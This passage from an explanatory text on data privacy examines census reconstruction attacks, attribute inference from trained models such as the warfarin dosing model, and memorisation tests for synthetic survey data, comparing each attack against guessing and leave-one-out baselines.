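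Suppose a block of ten people includes exactly one woman aged 34, and a "reconstruction" of the block lists ten women aged 34. If matching is done with replacement, all ten records match and the score is 100%, but without replacement only one matches and the score is 10%.

Random guesses are more varied than that, so the rule matters less for them, but it still matters. Imagine a block of 250 people in which 170 combinations of age and sex are equally likely. The chance that a randomly chosen combination is present is

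1 − (169/170)²⁵⁰ ≈ 77%,

which is close to the 75.8% in the simulation. Now suppose someone submits 250 random guesses and each resident can match only one of them. For each combination, the number of matches is the number of residents who have it or the number of guesses that name it, whichever is smaller. On average, about 56% of the guesses match.

Comparing 40.9% with 46.48% was unfair to the Bureau because the first figure came from a more generous rule. But a match rate of 56% from pure guesswork is still high. The stricter rule reduces accidental matches but doesn't eliminate them.

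### Guessing from the address alone

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar case using real census tables instead of simulated blocks. The Bureau had tested an attacker who knows a person's address, age and sex and uses the rebuilt records to infer their race and ethnicity. Francis calculated that this attacker could make a guess for 85% of people and was right 75% of the time.

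Francis's own method needs only a person's address. It guesses that the person has the most common race and ethnicity on their block. He excluded blocks where the most common group had fewer than five adults, since naming such a small group might itself expose someone. The guesses covered 98% of people and were again right 75% of the time. For 11% of people, the guess was practically certain to be right because everyone counted on the block had the same race and ethnicity.

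Francis applied this method to a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new system for 2020, which adds random noise to the counts. The guesses were about as accurate as with the original 2010 tables. He argued that if guessing a person's race from their block is a breach of privacy, the new system does not prevent it. If it is not a breach, he argued, the Bureau had no grounds for calling its own attack one, since that attack did no better and used more information about the person.

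He thought the guess was legitimate because the Bureau accepts inferences such as guessing that a resident of Montana is White. A later paper, *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), calls it an "allowed inference error" to count such a guess as a privacy failure, and describes the census attack as the highest-profile example.

Jarmin and colleagues reply that Francis and the Bureau measured their results differently, and that census records the Bureau had filled in statistically also affected Francis's figures. A more basic problem is that two methods can be right equally often but about different people. Francis's guess is wrong about everyone who differs from the most common group on their block. If the Bureau's attack is right about many of those people, it reveals information that his guess cannot, even if both are right 75% of the time.

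### The Bureau's two guessing baselines

Abowd and colleagues tested this with two baselines. The most-common-value guess, which is essentially Francis's method, gives every resident the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The proportional guess picks a combination at random for each resident, with probabilities equal to the shares on the block. If 70% of residents are White and 30% are Black, it picks White 70% of the time.

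Both baselines start with the correct number of people of each sex and age band on the block, taken from the swapped file, which leaves only race and ethnicity to guess. This makes the baselines harder to beat than Ruggles and Van Riper's null model, in which age and sex were guesses too.

Abowd and colleagues illustrate the baselines with a block of ten non-Hispanic people, nine White and one Asian. A leave-one-out comparison removes each person in turn and tests what someone could guess about them from the other nine.

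| Person removed | Who remains | Commonest-value guess | Chance that the proportional guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A White resident | 8 White, 1 Asian | White (right) | 8/9 |
| The Asian resident | 9 White | White (wrong) | 0 |

The commonest-value guess is right about nine people out of ten, or 90%. The expected score of the proportional guess is

(9 × 8/9 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 80%.

The paper's figure of 81.1% for the proportional guess is based on a one-in-nine chance of guessing correctly for the Asian resident. That chance is actually zero, as the paper's description of the example implies, because removing the Asian resident leaves nobody Asian on the block.

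Repeating this for everyone in the country would take too long, so the Bureau left each person's record in when it calculated the shares. In the example, the commonest-value guess still scores 90%, and the proportional guess scores

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

This shortcut favours the guesser. The proportional guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right about the Asian resident only because the shares include that resident's own answer. An attack that beats these baselines would therefore beat a strict leave-one-out baseline by even more.

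As in Lincoln County, an average can be misleading here. A release that exposed all ten answers would score 100%, only ten percentage points above guessing the most common value every time.

### People unlike their neighbours

The Bureau's full test was a simulated reidentification, in which an attacker has a list of named people and wants to add their race and ethnicity. The attacker takes a person's block, sex and age from the list, looks for a rebuilt record with the same values, and copies its race and ethnicity onto the list. Abowd and colleagues call this a putative reidentification, or a link for short. They compared each link with the person's edited census answers. The attack's precision is the share of links that are correct.

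They used two lists. The first combined data the Bureau had bought from four commercial suppliers around 2010, but only 37% of its records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. The second simulated a much better-informed attacker by taking block, sex and age directly from the census answers of 276 million people.

The table shows precision with the commercial list. The right-hand column covers only the people whom Abowd and colleagues consider most vulnerable. These people did not have the most common race and ethnicity on their block, nobody else on the block shared their sex and age band, and the published tables allowed only one reconstruction of the block.

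| Where the attacker gets race and ethnicity | Everyone | Most vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| Edited census answers | 49.4% | 100% |
| Swapped file | 48.5% | 96.4% |
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Commonest-value guess | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Proportional guess | 39.9% | 20.9% |

For the population as a whole, the critics were right. Guessing the most common value beat the reconstruction by almost five points, and Abowd and colleagues accept this. But the same column shows that an average is a poor test of disclosure. Because so many addresses on the commercial list were wrong or out of date, even an attacker who held the confidential answers would have been right only 49.4% of the time, just 3.5 points better than guessing.

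For the most vulnerable people, the reconstruction was right 95.4% of the time, almost as often as the swapped file. Guessing the most common value on the block was nearly always wrong, because these people differ from that value. The guess was occasionally right, probably because it came from the swapped file, where a block's most common value sometimes differed from the one in the edited answers.

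The two columns are not comparable because the right-hand one includes only people whom the commercial list placed on the correct block. Part of the rise from 41.2% to 95.4% therefore comes from leaving out bad addresses. The results for the better-informed attacker do not have this problem, and they show the same pattern. Across everyone, the reconstruction scored 77.9% and the most-common-value guess 76.6%. For the most vulnerable people, the reconstruction scored 95.2%, the most-common-value guess 2.5% and the proportional guess 20.2%.

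These results come close to a leave-one-out comparison. As with the White man aged 67–69 in the Alabama block, the attacker would have had no record to link to if the person had not answered the census.

According to the paper's summary, an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million vulnerable people with 95% accuracy, but that rate applies only to the people the attacker could link to a rebuilt record. Even the better-informed attacker could link only 2.418 million of the 3.364 million vulnerable people. The attacker correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 2.301 million, which is 95% of those linked but about 68% of the whole group. Record swapping accounts for the missing links, since an attacker who held the swapped file would have made the same number of links. Swapping thus kept more than a quarter of these people from being linked, but it gave little protection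 to the rest.

The 95% precision shows how badly the tables exposed a group of people, but an attacker choosing their own targets could have a lower success rate. Abowd and colleagues used the confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours, and an outsider could not select exactly the same people. An outsider could select the rebuilt records that differ from the rest of their block, but some of those would belong to households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere.

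The effect extended to all of the roughly 23.8 million people who lived in blocks of fewer than 100 residents and differed from the most common value in their block. The reconstruction was right about them more than half the time, beating the proportional guess by at least 32.6 percentage points. Its advantage shrank in larger blocks, and in the largest it did little better than the proportional guess.

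Ruggles and Van Riper question whether this matters, since census answers are not very sensitive and outsiders can often find the same facts in voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration. They suggest that an attacker could use other census tables, on household relationships, to learn whether a couple is same-sex or a child is adopted. They did not carry out that larger attack, but such facts are harder to guess from the neighbours, so guessing baselines would probably be less accurate.

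### The same attack on the 2020 protections

Francis suspected that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on data protected by the 2020 system as on the original 2010 tables. Abowd and colleagues tested this by applying the new system to the 2010 answers. For the most vulnerable people, precision fell to about 22%, from 95.4% with the commercial list and 95.2% for the better-informed attacker. The proportional guess did hardly worse, scoring between 20% and 21%.

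The attacker also found far fewer people to make claims about. The noise changed how many people of each sex and age band appeared on a block, so many of the records the attacker needed were no longer there. For the better-informed attacker, the number of links fell from 2.418 million to 671,000, and the number of correct links fell from 2.301 million to 147,000.

Swapping did much worse in the same test. After the Bureau swapped 5% of households, an attacker with the commercial list was right about 98.2% of the links to the most vulnerable people. That is higher than for the actual 2010 tables, probably because the Bureau had concentrated its 2010 swaps on the smallest blocks and the experiment did not. When 50% of households were swapped, the attacker was still right about 76.4% of these links.

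Francis's results fit with these. He found that guessing the most common value was about as accurate under the new system as before, except in blocks with fewer than ten people, where the noise distorted the counts substantially. A method that protects individual answers while preserving facts about neighbourhoods should have this effect, since guesses about the majority still work but the attack on people who differ from it does not. The leave-one-out comparison gives a reason to allow the first inference and prevent the second, whereas Francis assumed in his dilemma that the Bureau had to treat both in the same way.

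### Ranking the rebuilt records

An attacker also needs to know which rebuilt records to believe because, as Ted points out, an attack isn't very convincing if its information might not be real. Where solution variability is zero, the attacker has proof that each record is in the swapped file. Where it is higher, *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) proposes repeating the reconstruction many times and trusting the records that keep appearing.

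Their program begins each run with a file of randomly chosen records. Let *D* be the confidential file, *D*′ the program's current file, and *Q*(*D*) and *Q*(*D*′) the lists of statistics computed from them. The attacker knows *Q*(*D*), because the agency has published it. The program tries to make the distance between the two lists,

‖*Q*(*D*′) − *Q*(*D*)‖,

as small as possible. Categories such as sex have no values in between, so the program temporarily replaces them with continuous numbers, which it can adjust in small steps. At the end it rounds these numbers, partly at random, to get ordinary records again. Because of the random choices, each run produces a different file. Dick and colleagues made 100 runs, pooled all the files, and ranked each distinct record by how often it appeared in the pool.

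Dick and colleagues support the ranking with an idealised argument. Suppose each run drew fairly from all the files that could have produced the published statistics. A record that appeared in 90 out of 100 runs would then have about a 90% chance of being in the confidential file. They admit that their program probably doesn't draw files this way, so the ranking has to be tested.

Their measure of success is the match rate among the *k* highest-ranked records:

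match rate = (number of the top *k* records that are in *D*) / *k*.

If 18 of the top 20 records are in the confidential file, the match rate at *k* = 20 is 90%. Each distinct record counts once, however many people in the file share it. A useful ranking should have a match rate that is high for small *k* and falls as *k* grows.

A high match rate could come from guessing common types of people, so Dick and colleagues compared it with a series of baselines. Each baseline ranks records by how common they are in some population, from the whole country down to the state, county, tract and block. For the most local baseline, they randomly split the people in the area into two halves. They computed the statistics from one half and tried to reconstruct its records from them, and used the second half as a list of guesses. The second half contains the same kinds of people but had no influence on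 the statistics, so this resembles a leave-one-out comparison with half the file left out at once.

The real census answers are secret, so Dick and colleagues treated an artificial census file released by the Bureau as the truth. They attacked 50 tracts and 300 blocks. When the attack started from random records, it beat every baseline except the most local one. When they gave the attacker the same local knowledge as that baseline, by starting each run from the unused half, the attack beat that baseline too. The published statistics therefore gave the attacker information about the area beyond what other people's records provided.

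In the tract experiments where the attack did not have to recover a person's block, the match rate stayed above 90% until *k* was about half the number of distinct records in the file. The artificial file has some odd features, though. For instance, an unusual number of records appear in it exactly five times. When someone splits such a file at random, a record with five copies ends up in both halves with probability

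1 − 2/2⁵ = 93.75%,

so the unused half was an unrealistically good source of guesses. For this reason, Dick and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with the baselines than on the match rates themselves.

They also attacked files drawn from the American Community Survey, a more detailed Bureau survey, using up to 21 attributes per person. The attacker received only counts for every pair or every set of three attributes. In both cases the attack beat the unused half even from a random start, and sets of three worked much better than pairs.

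Keller and Abowd, who both worked for the Bureau, welcomed these results in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*. They argued that an attacker can put people at risk by rebuilding some of the records with confidence, without rebuilding the whole database. The ranking provides only part of that confidence. It shows an attacker which records to trust most, but not the probability that a given record is real, and the attacker could not calculate the match rate without the confidential file.

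### The commonest records rank highest

In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments with Dick and colleagues' program and counted how many people in the file shared each record. The records at the top of the ranking were those shared by the most people. The correlation between a record's number of copies in the file and its frequency in the reconstructions was between 0.71 and 0.99. In the block experiments, as many as 800 people shared the same record. An attacker who reconstructed a record shared by 800 people would have a one-in-800 chance of naming the right person.

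The ranking was poor at finding rare records. Among the records that appeared only once in 100 runs from a random start, at most 0.2% were real records belonging to a single person, and nearly all the rest were false. Depending on the experiment, the program produced 4 to 48 times as many distinct false records as the file contained distinct records. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the ranking misses the people most at risk of reidentification.

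Dick, Dwork and colleagues had already responded to an earlier form of this objection in *Reply to Sanchéz et al* (2023), arguing that having the same record as other people does not protect anyone's privacy. Sánchez and colleagues quote the reply's example of two married men, both aged 46, with the same race and education. If the rest of their records also match, an attacker who reconstructs the shared record learns both men's citizenship and income. This is attribute disclosure, as in Ben's case at the diabetes clinic.

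Sánchez and colleagues answer that the attacker can be certain only if three conditions hold. First, nobody else in the file can share the two men's known characteristics but have a different citizenship or income. Second, the file must cover the whole population, or the men might not be in it. Third, the reconstruction must not produce false records that show different incomes for men of the same description. They consider the third condition impossible to meet because the program produces so many false records.

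A reconstruction can be uncertain without being guesswork, because the false records don't all carry equal weight. If the true record for a particular group of people appeared in most runs and each false one only once or twice, ranking records by how often they appeared would favour the true one. Finding out whether this usually happens requires results for individual groups, not just the overall match rate or the total number of false records.

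Sánchez and colleagues make a stronger case about the records at the top of the ranking. If 800 people share a record and one of them had never answered the census, the record would still belong to the other 799, so rebuilding it reveals almost nothing that depends on any one answer. But when the attack beats the baseline, which is the unused half of a split file, the extra matches must come mostly from less common records. A record with many copies almost certainly appears in both halves, so it helps the baseline as much as the attack. The experiments therefore show that the statistics exposed something about the people behind them, but an attacker who started at the top of the ranking would mostly find records that could have been guessed.

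### Why frequent text is weaker evidence

A researcher could try the same approach with a language model by sampling thousands of outputs, ranking them by frequency and checking whether the top ones appear in the training data. This is riskier than with census records. Every run of a census reconstruction is fitted to the published counts for one area, so a record can appear often because those counts require it, even if it would be unusual elsewhere. A program that samples text has no such counts to fit and follows the model's probabilities, which can be high for any wording that many training items share.

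The idealised argument for ranking by frequency does not carry over to language models either. In that argument, each run is a draw from the possible versions of the confidential file, so a record's frequency estimates the chance that it is in the real file. But a sample from a language model is a text, not a possible set of training data. A sentence that appears in 90 of 100 samples is a very likely continuation of the prompt, but it does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being in the training data, and the model may not depend on any single item that contains it.

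In the hospital example, suppose the model gives the patient's phone number a probability of only 0.02 when someone enters the patient's name. The last column shows how many times more likely each output is because the patient's note was in the training data.

| Output | Expected count in 100 samples | Probability with the note | Probability without the note | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | about 1.02 |
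| Telephone number | 2 | 0.02 | one in a billion | 20 million |

The diagnosis ranks far above the telephone number by frequency but below it by the ratio, and only the ratio indicates memorisation.

Checking the outputs against the training data would not correct the mistake. The diagnosis appears in the patient's note and in thousands of others, so it would count as a match. As with Ruggles and Van Riper's large blocks, the more text there is to search, the more likely a common phrase is to turn up by chance. Even if each distinct output were counted only once, the 65 copies of the diagnosis would still count as one match.

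A better check is to look for the same outputs in case notes that the developer did not use for training. These notes would serve the same purpose as the unused half of the census file. The diagnosis would be common there too, so it would be no surprise to see it in the model's output. The telephone number would almost certainly be missing from them. But a researcher who examined only the most frequent outputs might discard the number before making that comparison.

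## Inferring a person's hidden attribute from a trained model

When an attacker uses a machine-learning model to infer a person's hidden attribute correctly, the answer may come from that person's training record or from a general pattern the model learned. Researchers' argument over this distinction began with work on a blood-thinning drug. It resembles a dispute over census data, in which the Census Bureau's critics asked whether an attacker who correctly named a respondent's race had learned it from that person's form or from the neighbourhood.

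### The warfarin dispute

Warfarin helps prevent strokes, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the difference comes from a gene called VKORC1, which has three possible genotypes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear model to the records of 2,644 patients to predict a patient's dose from genotype, age, height, weight and other details. They then used the model in reverse, to infer a patient's genotype from the dose and the other details.

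Their attacker knows a patient's actual dose and background but not the genotype. The attacker enters the patient's details once with each genotype and compares the predicted doses with the actual one. If the genotype is the only unknown, each candidate *g* gets the score

score(*g*) = Pr[*g*] × Pr[actual dose | dose the model predicts for *g*],

and the attacker picks the highest. The first factor is how common the genotype is, and the second depends on how large the model's errors usually are.

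The attack inferred the correct genotype for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that such models put patients' genetic privacy at risk.

According to *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025), the main objection comes from a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. Genotype and dose are correlated, so correctly guessing a patient's genotype may not show that the model leaked anything about the patients in its training data. A model that predicts doses well has to capture this correlation, and anyone who knows it can infer a genotype from a dose, whether or not the patient was in the data.

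Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked 853 patients whom they had left out of training. Accuracy was about 55%, three points lower than for patients in the training data. The objection therefore accounts for most of the result, since about 19 of the 22 points that the attack gained over guessing the most common genotype applied equally to patients outside the data. Accuracy was also lower for left-out patients on average over 100 other ways of dividing the patients, so the model probably retained a little about the people it was fitted to.

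### Guessing without the model

The 36% baseline is easy to beat because it ignores everything the attacker knows about the patient. Jayaraman and Evans used a harder one in 2022, and their test changed how researchers judge these attacks. They compared each attack with imputation, which fills in a missing value from other people's complete records. Survey agencies do this routinely when someone skips a question. The imputer trains a small neural network on the other records and picks the value *t* with the highest

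Pr[*t* | the person's other attributes],

without using the model under attack.

The comparison used two data sets. Texas-100X contains 925,128 hospital records, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 contains about 1.7 million records from a 2019 Census Bureau survey, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. Each model trained on 50,000 records.

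Earlier attacks used only a model's outputs. One, by Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), tries each possible value and keeps those for which the model behaves as if the completed record had been in its training data. Jayaraman and Evans tested such attacks on gender and on race or ethnicity in both the census and hospital data. In three of the four tests, the attacks did no better than always guessing the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans also strengthened one attack by adding imputation, and only this version beat that guess in every test. It scored close to imputation alone. For ethnicity in the hospital data, it was right 74% of the time and imputation 72%. The largest difference between the two was five percentage points, for gender in the census data.

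Average accuracy can hide the cases that matter most, as it did for the 2010 census. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 training records and asked it to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (28% of the hospital records) or Asian (6% of the census records).

They also designed an attack that uses the model's internals. The attacker takes some outside records whose ethnicity they know and sets the ethnicity in each one to "Hispanic". Some neurons, the small computing units inside the network, respond more strongly when that entry is true than when it is false. The attacker finds the ten neurons that best separate the true entries from the false ones and uses them to rank the candidates.

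The table shows the percentage of the 100 chosen people who had the attribute, depending on how many outside records the attacker had.

| Data and method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Hospital: model outputs | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Hospital: model internals | 49 | 52 | 47 |
| Census: imputation | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Census: model outputs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
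| Census: model internals | 85 | 82 | 67 |

The outputs alone were no better than picking people at random. The internals were useful, but only to an attacker who knew little about the population. With 5,000 outside records from the same population, imputation did better. With 500 or 50, the attack on the internals won on both data sets. (Imputation on the census data did worse with 500 records than with 50, so the exact size of the attack's lead there is doubtful.)

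Unrepresentative outside records sometimes had a similar effect. When the attacker had 5,000 records from the smallest Texas hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, imputation fell to 44%, while the attack on the model's internals stayed at 49%. In the census data, imputation still reached 90% with 5,000 records from the least populous areas.

### Four cells instead of two

If an attack infers the attribute more accurately than imputation does, the attacker gained information from the model. The model may have retained individual records, or it may only have learned a pattern that the attacker lacked. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the attack's accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on people outside it.

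Suppose the hospital picks 2,000 patients and trains a model on a random half of them. An attacker tries to infer which of the 2,000 smoke, first using the model and then by imputing the answer from a few outside records. These invented figures show how often the attacker is right.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| With the model | 70% | 64% |
| Without the model | 52% | 50% |

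The model improves guesses about the patients outside the training data by

64 − 50 = 14 points.

None of this can come from their own records, so it measures learned regularities. For the patients in the training data, the improvement is 70 − 52 = 18 points. The difference between the two improvements measures retained records:

(70 − 52) − (64 − 50) = 4 points.

The bottom row is needed because the patients in the training data happened to be slightly easier to guess. Comparing only 70% with 64% would have put the retained part at six points. Yeom and colleagues measure attribute inference by this simpler difference between training and other records, which works when the two groups are equally easy to guess.

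What the attacker already knows affects the two measures differently. Suppose a better-informed attacker could reach 66% and 64% without the model, and still 70% and 64% with it. The learned part would fall to zero, but the retained part would still be four points. This explains why the attack on the hospital model's internals beat imputation by 23 points when the attacker had 50 outside records, but did 13 points worse than imputation with 5,000.

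Jayaraman and Evans reported all four cells for models trained with differential privacy at ε = 1. In the hospital data, the attack on the internals was right about 49% of the people it picked from the training records and 48% of those it picked from other records. Imputation scored 62% and 63%. The retained part is therefore

(49 − 62) − (48 − 63) = 2 points,

which is within the margin of error. But differential privacy limits this very difference, so the result says little about ordinary models.

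For ordinary models, the researchers identified the hospital patients whom the attack on the model's internals exposed but imputation missed, about 39 in each run, and retrained the model without their records. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed. The retrained model had never seen those patients' records, so it must have learned about them from other people's. Removing their records may have protected the other 16, or they may no longer have been exposed because two training runs never give quite the same model. Retraining with all 39 records included would have shown how many patients stop being exposed by chance.

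The hospital model fit its training records unusually closely, naming the right procedure for 61% of them but only 46% of new patients. A model can evidently retain information about its training records without making a particular attribute, such as ethnicity, easier to infer.

### Later tests of attribute inference

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, argue that the comparison with imputation makes attacks look too weak. Imputation does well when its outside records resemble the training data, a condition they consider unrealistic, and averaging over everyone hides groups for whom the attack works better. They built 19 training sets from each of the same two data sets, varying the correlation between the hidden attribute and the model's output. Their output-only attacks generally improved as the correlation strengthened. Imputation did not match this improvement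 because its outside records lacked the stronger correlation.

The attacker can also find the vulnerable groups without any outside records. The attacker enters the same person twice, once as married and once as single, and notes how much the model's confidence changes. A larger change across a group suggests a stronger correlation there, so the attacker concentrates on its members. This makes attribute inference a more practical threat than the averages implied. Still, a correlation shared by a whole group is a learned regularity, and it would probably also expose members whose records were never in the training data.

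Two more recent papers each use one of the comparisons from the four-cell table. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) counts an attack on protected data as successful only if it beats a baseline that does not use those data, and by a larger margin than it would if the hidden values were randomly shuffled. This rules out lucky guesses, but the attack could still succeed through learned regularities. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares the model under attack with a second model of the same design, trained with the same settings on different records. If the first model is consistently better at revealing its own records' attributes, this suggests memorisation. The inference is safe only if both sets of records come from the same population, since otherwise the first model may have learned a pattern that suits those records better.

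### Removing the pattern before the test

Mao and colleagues separate the two sources of information in another way. Before publishing any statistics from a test file, they replace everyone's hidden attribute with the result of a coin toss. Age, sex and race then don't help predict it, so nobody can guess it with more than 50% accuracy without the published statistics.

Suppose a file lists each of 20 women in their thirties as Hispanic or not according to a coin toss, and a published table shows that 15 of them are listed as Hispanic. An attacker who knows that Anna is one of the 20 can put the probability that she is listed as Hispanic at 15/20, or 75%. If her record had been left out, the count for the other 19 would not have helped the attacker predict her coin toss, and the probability would have stayed at 50%. The 25-point gain therefore depends entirely on her record. With real ethnicities,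 the same count could also reveal that most women in the area are Hispanic, so the gain could come from both her record and that wider pattern.

The DeSIA attack has two stages. The first uses the kind of integer program that the Census Bureau used, plus the knowledge that exactly one person in the file has the target's age, sex and race. The program finds a file that fits the published counts, records the target's attribute in it, and then searches for another fitting file in which that attribute has a different value. If no such file exists, the attacker has proved the target's attribute.

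If both values of the attribute are possible, the attacker builds 20,000 imitation files from similar people, adds the target to each with a randomly chosen value, and computes the same statistics. The attacker then trains a simple classifier on these examples to recognise how the statistics differ when the target has the attribute, and applies it to the real statistics.

Ted's list of common objections to the census reconstruction includes the claim that such attacks need a huge number of statistics. Mao and colleagues published only one count for every four people, using files of roughly 450 people from artificial census data. DeSIA ranked a random person with the attribute above a random person without it 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the best existing reconstruction attack. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it still identified 14% of the people who had the attribute,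 or 6% when people for whom the attacker had proof were excluded.

Because of the coin tosses, these results measure individual leakage, not population inference. They don't show how accurately the attacker would guess real ethnicities, when both would help. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) randomises only the target's attribute, leaving the patterns among everyone else intact. Either way, the tester has to change the data before the release, so the method cannot assess an already trained model. Some training items, such as the telephone number in the hospital example, are already close to random.

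### When the pattern itself is the risk

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, showed that an attacker can infer a person's hidden attributes from regularities alone. He added the noise required for differential privacy to counts from survey data on about 30,000 adults, then used the noisy counts to build a classifier that predicts a person's occupation or marital status. The classifier was about as accurate for people he had withheld from the counts as for people he had included. In some tests, its accuracy reached 85% on the predictions it made with the highest confidence.

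If any improved guess counts as a privacy risk, as Cormode argues, the relevant comparison is between the rows of the four-cell table. The invented hospital model creates a risk of 18 points for patients in its training data and 14 points for other patients, so both groups have grounds for complaint. On this view, Jayaraman and Evans's attack on model internals is also a privacy problem whenever the attacker has few outside records, even if the model retained no one's record.

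Cormode's comparison depends on what attackers could learn elsewhere, and by early 2013 more than fifty papers had sought warfarin dosing formulas that used these genes. An attacker could have applied an existing formula in reverse, so releasing one more model probably added less than the full 22 points.

His view also implies different remedies, because neither withholding a record nor differential privacy reliably removes the learned part. In the hospital data, differential privacy cut the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, yet the attack on its internals worked about as well as before. With warfarin, strong noise hid the genotypes by obscuring the link between gene and dose that doctors needed. In Fredrikson and colleagues' simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm by up to 26% compared with ordinary fixed dosing.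 They suggest that when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly, restricting who can use the model may be the best answer.

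## Synthetic survey records made by generative models

Agencies restrict who can use their most detailed survey records. Researchers often have to work in a secure environment without internet access, and staff check their results before anything leaves. Raab (2026), in *It does what it says on the tin*, adds that getting access can be slow and difficult. Agencies can instead give researchers synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by a model fitted to the confidential file. Because these models are trained on ordinary survey records, disclosure control applies to them more directly than to any other generative models.

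The statistician Donald Rubin proposed fully synthetic data in 1993. Researchers can use it for teaching, for planning a project, for writing code while they wait for access to the real data, or in place of the real data. Williams, Seeman and Morrison (2026) report in *tidysynthesis* that the US Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service have adopted synthetic products, but agencies remain cautious. Raab found few British releases outside secure environments that are useful for more than writing code, and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 rules out synthetic records in new Census Bureau products.

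### A generator fitted to ten people

Williams and colleagues describe a common method that builds each record one attribute at a time. For a record with *p* attributes,

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₚ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ₋₁).

The probability of a synthetic survey record is the product of the probabilities of its attributes, each conditional on the earlier ones, just as a language model multiplies the probabilities of tokens. The statistical agency fits a separate small model for each attribute, often a decision tree, which sorts people into groups by their earlier attributes and draws a value from the matching group. The generator overfits and may copy real people's records if the groups are very small, but it underfits and loses the patterns that researchers need if they are very large.

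Suppose an agency has surveyed 20 people in a town. It fits a generator to ten of their records, holds back the other ten, and generates ten synthetic records.

| Born in | Age | Job | Hearing loss | People in training | People held out | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 50–59 | Quarry worker | Yes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Scotland | 30–39 | Teacher | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Malta | 40–49 | Teacher | Yes | 1 (Clara) | 0 | 0 |
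| Malta | 50–59 | Quarry worker | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Clara is the only person in the town who was born in Malta. The generator draws the country of birth first, so each synthetic record has a one-in-ten chance of being Maltese. To avoid copying, its trees need at least four people in a group. One Maltese person is too few, so the generator ignores the country and draws an age from all ten people. Four of the ten are 50–59, and all four are quarry workers with hearing loss. The probability of the record in the last row is therefore

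1/10 × 4/10 × 1 × 1 = 4%.

If the agency had left Clara out, the model could not have generated the Maltese record, because nobody else could have supplied the word "Malta". Anyone who knows that she is the town's only Maltese resident can now tell that she took part in the survey. In the other nine synthetic records, quarry workers lose their hearing and young teachers don't, which is equally true of the held-out people. A measure of memorisation should therefore flag only the Maltese record.

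### Distance to the closest real record

The most common measure takes each synthetic record *s* and finds the nearest record *x* in the training data:

DCR(*s*) = min dist(*s*, *x*).

For categorical data, the distance is usually the number of attributes that differ between two records. Nine of the ten synthetic records have a distance of 0, so each is identical to a real person's record. On its own, this looks as if the model copied those records.

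Synthetic records that are identical to real ones are unavoidable when the attributes have few possible combinations. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, give the example of a file of 1,000 people with two attributes, sex and whether the person is an expert in privacy metrics. If people are spread evenly over the four combinations, every synthetic record matches about 250 real ones, so it singles out nobody.

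Deleting synthetic records that match real people would make the privacy problem worse. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) points out that if a large synthetic file lacked a record it ought to contain, a reader could infer that the agency had removed it for matching a real person. The paper instead proposes using held-out people as a control group. For each synthetic record, the agency checks whether the nearest real person is in the training data or in a held-out group of equal size, and splits ties equally. If the generator has learned only general patterns, about half the synthetic records should be closer to the training data.

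Some versions focus on the closest records, where copying would be most visible. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) splits the real data in two and measures the distance from each record in one part to the nearest record in the other. It then uses a low percentile of those distances as a cut-off and compares how many synthetic and real records have distances below it.

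In the invented survey, the control group corrects the false alarm. Nine synthetic records are at distance 0 from both groups. The Maltese quarry worker's record is at distance 1 from both, because it differs from those of the Scottish quarry workers only in country of birth. Every comparison is a tie, so the result is exactly 50%, a perfect score, and the file passes. But the file still reveals that Clara took part. The measure misses this because the revealing record differs from hers in both age and job, and her unique birthplace has no more weight than any other attribute.

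### Files that pass the distance test and still leak

The same thing happened with real data. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, examined a file drawn from the 1994 US census in which only one person's country of birth was "Holland-Netherlands". When they trained a neural generator with this person's record, 92% of the synthetic files contained the country. When they replaced the record with someone else's, none did. Every file passed the distance test, and the synthetic records containing the country were not the ones closest to the real person's record.

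This is nearly a leave-one-out comparison, since only one record changed between the two sets of training runs. The result is clear because the two groups of files barely overlap. If half the files came from training with the record, checking each file for the country would classify 96% of them correctly.

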